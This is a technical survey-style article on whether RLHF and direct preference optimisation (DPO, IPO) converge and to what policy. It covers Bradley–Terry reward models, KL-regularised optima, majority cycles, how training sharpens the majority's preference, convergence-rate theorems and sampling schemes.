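# Do RLHF and direct preference optimization converge, and to what policy?

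## How models are trained on preferences, and what convergence can mean

A language model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt in many ways, few of which a user wants. Preference training narrows the range. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a training procedure then shifts the model towards the kind of answers they pick. The best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a scoring model to these choices and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a scoring model.

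*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based training to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. Early applications included simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, the standard example became OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers now also train on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but many qualities of an answer cannot be checked this way.

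Mathematically, a language model is a *policy* $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training converges if this distribution approaches a limit, and that limit is the policy it converges to.

### From choices to scores: the RLHF pipeline

A record of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and an annotator's choice between them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The annotator picks the polite answer, and the dataset stores the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one.

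Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two annotators made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time, roughly what we would expect if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers. Theorists therefore work with a preference probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) attributes the randomness to which annotator is drawn, so the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even if each annotator is consistent.

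RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for later training and usually also the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which later training should keep the model fairly close to.

Next comes the reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes

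$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that 73 per cent of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent. Training chooses the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

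where $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. Only differences between scores enter, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The team also trained reward models with one group of annotators held out at a time. These models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72 per cent accuracy and those of the held-out group with 70 per cent. These rates are close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

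The last stage is reinforcement learning. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

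The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the score for each unit of divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may put all its probability on one high-scoring answer.

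This objective has an exact solution, but computing it would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible. The trainer instead samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that do better than expected. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy. Some real systems also add terms to this objective. The InstructGPT models have a third term that raises the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some public benchmarks. Strictly speaking, theorems about the two-term objective do not cover these models.

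### DPO and IPO: losses without a reward model

Both DPO and its relative IPO (identity preference optimisation) work with a single quantity for each comparison:

$$h_\pi(y_w, y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

It measures how far training has moved the odds of the winner against the loser, relative to the reference policy. Training starts at $h_\pi = 0$. If the winner has become ten times more likely relative to the loser than it was before, $h_\pi$ is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The DPO loss is

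$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, so DPO drops the reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

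Azar and colleagues start IPO from a different objective, one with no scores in it. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the answers in the dataset, and let $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ be the chance that an annotator prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\mu$. IPO aims at

$$\max_\pi \;\; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the corresponding loss on recorded comparisons is, up to a constant factor,

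$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

So IPO has a finite target for $h_\pi$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, which means multiplying the winner's odds by about 150. But the DPO loss on a single comparison keeps falling however large $h_\pi$ becomes.

### Fixed data, fresh data and repeated rounds

Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed set of comparisons and *online* when it uses comparisons of answers the current policy produces. DPO and IPO in their original form are offline. Developers often reuse public datasets whose answers were written by another model. The resulting policy then depends heavily on *coverage*, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes as how well the data span the answers the policy might give.

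RLHF is only partly online, though it is commonly classed that way. The policy generates new answers throughout the reinforcement-learning stage, but the reward model that scores them may be trained entirely on human choices collected before that stage began.

In iterated training, developers collect comparisons on the latest policy, update the reward model if there is one, train a new policy, and repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe their last two stages as repeatable in this way, although most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. The reference policy can also change between rounds. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that practitioners now mix in comparisons of the current model's answers and periodically replace the reference with a newer model.

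Collecting new comparisons can also change the scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when no set of scores reproduces the preference probabilities exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the annotators compared. A new policy produces a different mix of answers, and so a different reward model, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

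### Majorities that go round in a circle

A *preference matrix* is the easiest way to see whether any set of scores can reproduce the probabilities. For one prompt and a finite list of answers, the entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. The diagonal entries are 1/2, and $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$.

Take three answers and three annotators. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. The first and third put A above B. The first and second put B above C. The second and third put C above A. Every vote is 2 to 1, and the votes go round:

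| Chance that an annotator prefers the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Munos et al. and Zeng et al. both use this example. Each annotator has a clear ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are pooled. No Bradley–Terry scores fit the matrix. A two-to-one preference requires a score difference of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so A would have to lead B, B lead C, and C lead A by that amount, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, minimizing the reward-model loss gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts an even split for every pair.

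The example has no *Condorcet winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. There would be one if the third annotator switched to the ranking A, C, B, because A would then beat both B and C 2 to 1.

### Four questions in one

"Does it converge?" can mean at least four things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Azar and colleagues prove that exactly one policy minimizes the IPO loss, provided that the reference policy, the policy that produced the data, and the policies being searched can all give the same answers. Without this condition, there may be more than one. For example, if three answers are possible but the data compare only two, the loss fixes the ratio between those two answers' probabilities but not the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it.

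The optimiser may not reach the best policy. The uniqueness proof applies when every answer has its own adjustable number, which makes the loss convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. A language model uses one set of parameters for all answers to all prompts, so the proof no longer applies. Practitioners also don't always train until the loss reaches a minimum, or stop when it does. In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, the loss on held-out data got worse after one pass through the data, but the team ran 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. The final policy therefore depends partly on when practitioners choose to stop training.

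The third question is whether the process settles when the data and the reward model change each round. Each round trains a new policy on data that the previous policy helped to generate. The process settles if these policies approach one that another round would leave unchanged. Good answers to the two previous questions do not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues analyse a model in which every round has exactly one optimum and the learner finds it exactly, yet they prove that for some settings the sequence of policies oscillates forever.

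Whether the end point is what people prefer depends on which people are meant and on what "prefer" means for a group. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. A group's preferred answer could be the Condorcet winner, but the three annotators above have none. It could be the answer with the highest average win rate (its *Borda score*), but all three answers tie in that example. Or the goal could be a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which may mix several answers.

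The ambiguity can arise even without a cycle in the preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly and three answers have scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. A policy that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second answer otherwise has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third answer scores 0.69, but annotators would prefer its answer in 50 out of 99 comparisons. The average score and the annotators' preferences favor different policies here because the example doesn't allow a policy that always gives the second answer, which would be best by both measures. A strong KL penalty can restrict the policy in a similar but less absolute way.

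### Last-iterate and average convergence

A sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ can approach a target $\pi^*$ in two senses. In *last-iterate convergence*, the current policy $\pi_T$ gets arbitrarily close to $\pi^*$ as $T$ grows. In *average convergence*, the mixture $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t$ does, even if $\pi_T$ itself does not. Last-iterate convergence implies average convergence, but not the reverse.

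In the example with three annotators, suppose each round's policy always gives the answer that beats the previous round's answer. The policies then cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Their average over many rounds approaches an even mixture of the three answers, which is the Nash equilibrium of this matrix, but each individual policy always gives a single answer and loses two votes to one against the next round's policy.

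Developers normally deploy the final model. To deploy the average, they would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer, which Munos and colleagues note is unattractive for language models because it takes so much memory. Averaging the networks' parameters takes less memory, and they test a version of it, but it only approximates a mixture of the policies. One can therefore infer little about the deployed model from a guarantee that the average converges.

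### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs establish what must happen under stated assumptions, which are usually severe. Chen and colleagues, for instance, fix one prompt and a finite list of answers and treat the preference matrix as known. A proof that training can oscillate in such a setting shows that the method does not rule out oscillation, but it does not show that large models oscillate. Experiments with simulated annotators replace people with a program whose preferences are known, so researchers can check the policy against those preferences at every step, including on strange answers that no human labelled. How far the results apply to real annotators depends on the simulator. One that ranks answers by a single score, for example, can never produce a majority cycle. Reports from real training runs involve actual people and full-size models, but developers change several things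 at once and seldom go back to test each change separately. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. They observed the instability at scale, but choosing a smaller model does not show what caused it.

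## Proofs for preferences that follow a single score

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with a true score $r(y)$ for each answer. Suppose also that unlimited comparisons cover every answer the policy might give, and that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Then RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, and there is a formula for it.

### The optimum, and how DPO inverts it

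Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. RLHF maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

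Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

If we put this expression for $r(y)$ into the objective, the reference terms cancel and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds against that answer are $e^{1/\beta}$ times what they were under the reference policy. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score.

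Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO from the equation for $r(y)$. It expresses the score through the policy, apart from the term $\beta \log Z$, which is too expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry involves only differences between scores, and in a difference the $Z$ terms cancel:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y,y')\big).$$

DPO therefore treats $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ as the policy's prediction of what annotators will choose and fits it to the recorded choices. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer $y$ and the predicted share is $q$, the average loss on that pair is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. DPO can therefore have a finite target even though its loss on a single comparison keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows, because the loss on comparisons where annotators chose the other answer rises. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions,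 every set of Bradley–Terry preferences corresponds to some policy in this way, so the change of variables loses no generality.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state as a proposition that $\pi^*$ maximises the RLHF objective and also minimises the DPO loss averaged over the whole population of comparisons. They do not present this result as new. They add that DPO, like IPO, has many other optima when some answers never appear in the comparisons, since the loss fixes only the ratios among the compared answers. RLHF does not have these other optima, because its objective includes every answer the policy might give. With full coverage, DPO does not have them either, although the equivalence can still fail on a finite dataset.

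### Sharpening a majority

When two answers have scores 1 apart, annotators prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the better one with probability $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which is 88 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.995 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. The right-hand column of the table covers the case where the better answer starts with a 10 per cent chance.

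| $\beta$ | Optimal probability of the better answer, reference 50 per cent | The same, reference 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

According to Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, standard implementations set the KL weight between 0.01 and 0.1. Even a bare majority does not stay bare in that range. If annotators split 51 to 49 and the reference policy is neutral, the optimum gives the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.01$. (These figures assume scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. Multiplying all scores and $\beta$ by the same number changes nothing.)

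So a policy that has converged has usually turned a majority into near-certainty instead of copying the split of opinion. Whether that is a fault depends on why the annotators disagree. Rafailov and colleagues argue for sharpening at the start of their paper. They say a model should learn that half of all people believe some misconception, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. If the 27 per cent who chose the other answer were careless, copying the split would mean giving a worse answer more than a quarter of the time. If they have different tastes or values, sharpening almost eliminates the answer they prefer. Both cases produce the same 73–27 split, and therefore the same optimum.

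### Proposals for matching the split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) address the second case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They want the policy to satisfy $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$ only for prompts that have no single correct answer. With two answers, this reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Comparing this with $\pi^*$ shows that standard RLHF produces the policy they want if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform over all answers, which no real language model is. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the policy practically ignores minority preferences. This can occur even with a perfect reward model.

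To find a penalty that does match, they add an unknown function $R(\pi(y))$ to the score, write down the condition for a maximum, and require the matching policy to satisfy it. The result is a differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

whose solutions are $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$ plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The trainer thus maximises score plus entropy, with no reference policy and no $\beta$ to choose.

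But the reference policy had also kept the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on the new objective, its perplexity was 2,344, against about 7 with standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and is low for fluent text. They suggest that this is probably because almost all possible texts are gibberish, on which the reward model's scores mean little, while the entropy term rewards spreading probability over them. Their revised method applies the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

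They tested the revision with PPO on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. For pairs of sampled answers, they compared the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's preference probabilities. The divergence between the two fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama. The average Llama answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, so the Llama models differ in answer length as well as in their balance of opinion.

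These numbers measure agreement with a reward model, not with people, and whole texts are an awkward unit for measuring opinion. As Xiao and colleagues note, a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, whatever opinion each expresses. They found that the reference models' relative probabilities for two sampled answers were mostly close to 0 or 1, and took this as a sign that preference collapse occurs in practice. But a model can express one opinion in many wordings, and the probability of the opinion is the sum over all of them, so lopsided probabilities for pairs of texts are compatible with a fairly even balance of opinions.

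Other proposals preserve disagreement among annotators by giving up the single score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a distribution over several reward functions, so that the share of them favouring an answer matches the share of annotators who do. Each reward function then yields its own policy. Any one of these policies may strongly favour one answer, but the mixture preserves the split, and developers need not sort annotators into groups beforehand. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a policy in proportion to the estimated shares of the population, with an adjustable parameter that moves it towards the Condorcet winner. When there are only two answers, the Condorcet winner is the majority's choice, so raising this parameter has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

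*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists ways to use a set of policies: showing the user several answers, distilling those answers into a consensus statement, sampling from the mixture of policies, and choosing the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. It warns that fitting a policy to each user separately may narrow what that user reads and reinforce their existing views.

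Matching the split of opinion is also different from writing as people do. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that even if the reference policy exactly reproduced the distribution of answers people would write, the optimum would move away from that distribution unless all of those answers had the same score. The study also used three estimators trained on human-written text to test whether annotators favour the more human-like answer in a pair. The estimators agreed only weakly with the annotators' choices, and among answers of similar length, agreement was at or below chance.

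### How fast gradient steps approach the optimum

We can know the formula for the optimum without knowing how long training takes to reach it. The standard benchmark for speed is *linear convergence*, in which each step multiplies the remaining error by a constant below one. Despite the name, the error decays exponentially with the number of steps.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove rates of this kind for both methods. They assume finite sets of prompts and answers, Bradley–Terry preferences, and a true score that is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. The policies are *log-linear*: the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of features, up to a normalising constant. They also assume that the optimal policy has this form. Their bounds for $n$ comparisons and $t$ steps, omitting constants, are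 as follows.

| Stage | Bound on the remaining optimisation error |
|---|---|
| Fitting the reward model | $(1 - 1/n)^t$ |
| Training the RLHF policy on the fitted rewards | $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$ |
| DPO | $\frac{1}{\beta}(1-\beta/n)^t$ |

Exponential decay can still be slow. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO bound takes about 69,000 steps to halve. These are upper bounds, so actual training may be much faster. The bounds for DPO and for the reward model measure error only along directions where the compared answers differ, so they do not constrain a feature that has the same value in both answers of every pair.

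DPO and the reward model converge to the best fit to $n$ comparisons, which differs slightly from the best fit to the population. More training steps cannot remove this gap. It shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF, where $d_R$ is the number of reward features, and like $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when comparisons are scarce relative to features, which they consider usual for language models, and that DPO can do better when comparisons are plentiful. In their analysis, DPO also does better if the true score is not a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then keeps a constant error however much data it has, while lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can shrink the corresponding term for DPO.

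The theorem that gives the very fast rate for the RLHF policy assumes that the columns of the policy feature matrix, one for each combination of prompt and answer, are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as there are combinations. Nika and colleagues argue that one can always construct suitable features for a given dataset. But if every possible text counts as an answer, this amounts to giving each text its own adjustable number.

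### Choosing which pairs to compare

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, give each answer its own number openly (the *tabular* case) and ask how the choice of pairs affects the speed of DPO. They define the error on a pair as

$$\delta(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') - \beta\, h_\pi(y,y'),$$

the difference between the true score gap and the gap implied by the policy. At the optimum it is zero for every pair. A gradient step raises an answer's number in proportion to how much more often annotators choose the answer than the policy predicts, summed over its opponents.

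The gradient thus depends on errors in predicted probability, not directly on $\delta$. The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 1/2 and flattens toward 0 and 1, so the same $\delta$ produces a weaker correction when one answer is strongly preferred. Shi and colleagues prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, exact gradients and uniformly chosen pairs, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. They also construct a case with three answers, scored 0, 1/3 and 1, in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

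The remedy is to draw lopsided pairs more often, in inverse proportion to the slope of the curve. For a score gap of $z$, one over the slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to uniformly drawn pairs. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one answer drawn from a distribution that favours high scores and the other from one that favours low scores. Mixing the two kinds of pair gives exactly the right weights, so a suitable step size cancels all of the error except terms of order $\delta^2$. Convergence becomes *quadratic*, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. The bound is $0.5^{2^T-1}$ if the sampler uses the true scores, and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ if it uses the policy's own estimate, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the sampler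 that uses the policy's estimate.

Quadratic convergence no longer holds when gradients are noisy, but Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers still quickly reduce the error to a small multiple of the noise. For the sampler based on the policy's estimate, this guarantee requires discarding some of the most lopsided pairs. They leave the corresponding question for uniform sampling open.

The language-model experiments replaced the uniform distribution with the current policy. Some pairs consisted of two ordinary samples. In others, one answer came from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's departures from the reference model, and the other came from a blend of the policy and the reference. A "gold" reward model labelled the pairs. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF prompts, the model trained this way beat the reference model on 80.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with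 73.3 per cent for ordinary DPO and 78.7 per cent for the best alternative. On a second prompt set, its lead over the best alternative was 0.9 points, less than the variation between training runs, and one of the alternatives was ahead after two rounds. Because the same reward model labelled the data and judged the results, the tests show which method learns that model's preferences fastest, but they do not show quadratic convergence in a language model.

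Sampling from the current policy can also make each batch of comparisons more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues study DPO in rounds, each of which draws a batch of pairs from the current policy, collects Bradley–Terry labels and minimises the DPO loss on that batch. As the policy approaches $\pi^*$, its samples better cover the answers that $\pi^*$ gives, so the next batch is more informative. For log-linear policies, they prove that the distance to $\pi^*$ shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by the batch size, provided that each batch exceeds a threshold that depends on $C$, a measure of how poorly a starting policy may cover $\pi^*$. A learner restricted to samples from the starting policy may need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Training in rounds needs only about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to overcome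 poor coverage, plus a term in $1/\varepsilon^2$ that does not involve $C$.

Every round in this scheme keeps the original reference policy. If each round used the previous policy as its reference instead, the exponential factors would multiply, and $K$ perfect rounds would lead to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(K r(y)/\beta)$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would sharpen the policy as much as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

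### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

In RLHF, the speed of the policy stage also depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy currently gives. In the tabular case, with one number $\theta_y$ per answer, the gradient of the average score is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. An answer gets a strong push only if it is reasonably likely and its score is well away from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, $r(y)-\bar r$ is tiny for them, and $\pi(y)$ is tiny for all the others. The KL penalty does not help at the start, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

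The optimum may still be far from the reference policy. Suppose one answer has a score of 1 and a reference probability of 0.001, and all other answers score 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives that answer 96 per cent of the time, yet the initial gradient on its logit is only about 0.001.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for the token-by-token policies that language models use. Their result depends on *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes as this variance goes to zero. They show that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times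 smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove, for tabular policies, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that, in the same setting, training with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly if the model gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

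In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, using a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. A strong public reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained one policy on a copy of this true reward with the scores squeezed together but the ranking unchanged. Its true reward rose more slowly than that of policies trained with less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training with some learned reward models even increased the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. The correlation for accuracy was negative, but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only a handful of models, one of them built to be accurate but slow to learn from.

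Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Multiplying all the scores by $c > 1$ would raise the variance, but it is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so it would also make the optimal policy sharper.

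### The distance to a neural network trained with PPO

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* that the closed-form solution behind DPO and IPO assumes a tabular policy. A neural network with enough capacity could still represent a policy close to $\pi^*$, but gradient steps are no longer guaranteed to find it.

They prove convergence for online RLHF with neural networks, but only for their own algorithm, which updates the reward model while accounting for how a change in rewards changes the policy, and therefore the answers that annotators will compare. The number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss satisfies "weak gradient domination", which means roughly that the gradient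 can be small only where the loss is already close to its lowest value. The results of Razin and colleagues give reason to doubt a similar assumption about the policy, whose objective can be almost flat far from the optimum.

None of these theorems covers PPO. Shi and colleagues prove their fastest rates for exact gradients over all pairs of answers, whereas PPO estimates its gradient from a sample of answers and limits the size of each update. The RLHF step that Nika and colleagues analyse resembles *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient using a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, and Razin and colleagues call the method impractical for large language models. The proofs for the policy stage also hold the reward model fixed, though in practice it can become less accurate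 as the policy's answers change.

Practitioners commonly run the policy stage for only a few passes through the prompts, so the deployed policy may still be far from $\pi^*$ and less sharp than the formula implies. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the mismatch with the annotators' split, but object that it does not change the target.

The labels may not follow Bradley–Terry either. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that in typical offline training a reward model labels the pairs, and the higher-scoring answer is always marked as the winner. With scores 1 apart, the better answer then wins 100 per cent of the time instead of 73. Because no labels favour the worse answer, DPO keeps increasing $h_\pi$ instead of settling at $\beta h_\pi = 1$. Shi and colleagues avoided this in their language-model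 tests by training on the probability implied by the reward model's scores instead of a single winner.

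## Proofs about DPO on a fixed dataset

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes ideal data and an unrestricted policy. Real datasets are finite and omit many answers, and real models can't represent every policy, so DPO can end up with a different policy.

### When one answer wins every comparison

If there is a single pair of answers and every recorded comparison went the same way, the DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$, or $h$ for short, grows. No policy minimises the loss, and in the limit the losing answer's probability is zero.

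The limit is the same for every $\beta$, but the path to it is not. As Azar and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry gives a win probability of 1 only when the score gap is infinite, and infinity divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite. For the policy to predict a 95 per cent win rate, $\beta h$ must be about 3. This divides the loser's odds by about 20 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 10 trillion when $\beta = 0.1$. The gradient weakens as $h$ grows, so $h$ increases only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and stopping early leaves it finite.

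The recorded comparisons for a pair of answers can be unanimous even when people disagree about which is better. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, three randomly drawn annotators will all choose it 51 per cent of the time, and a pair with only one recorded comparison is always unanimous. When a prompt has more than two answers, the loss has no minimum if the answers can be split into two groups so that those in one group won every comparison with those in the other.

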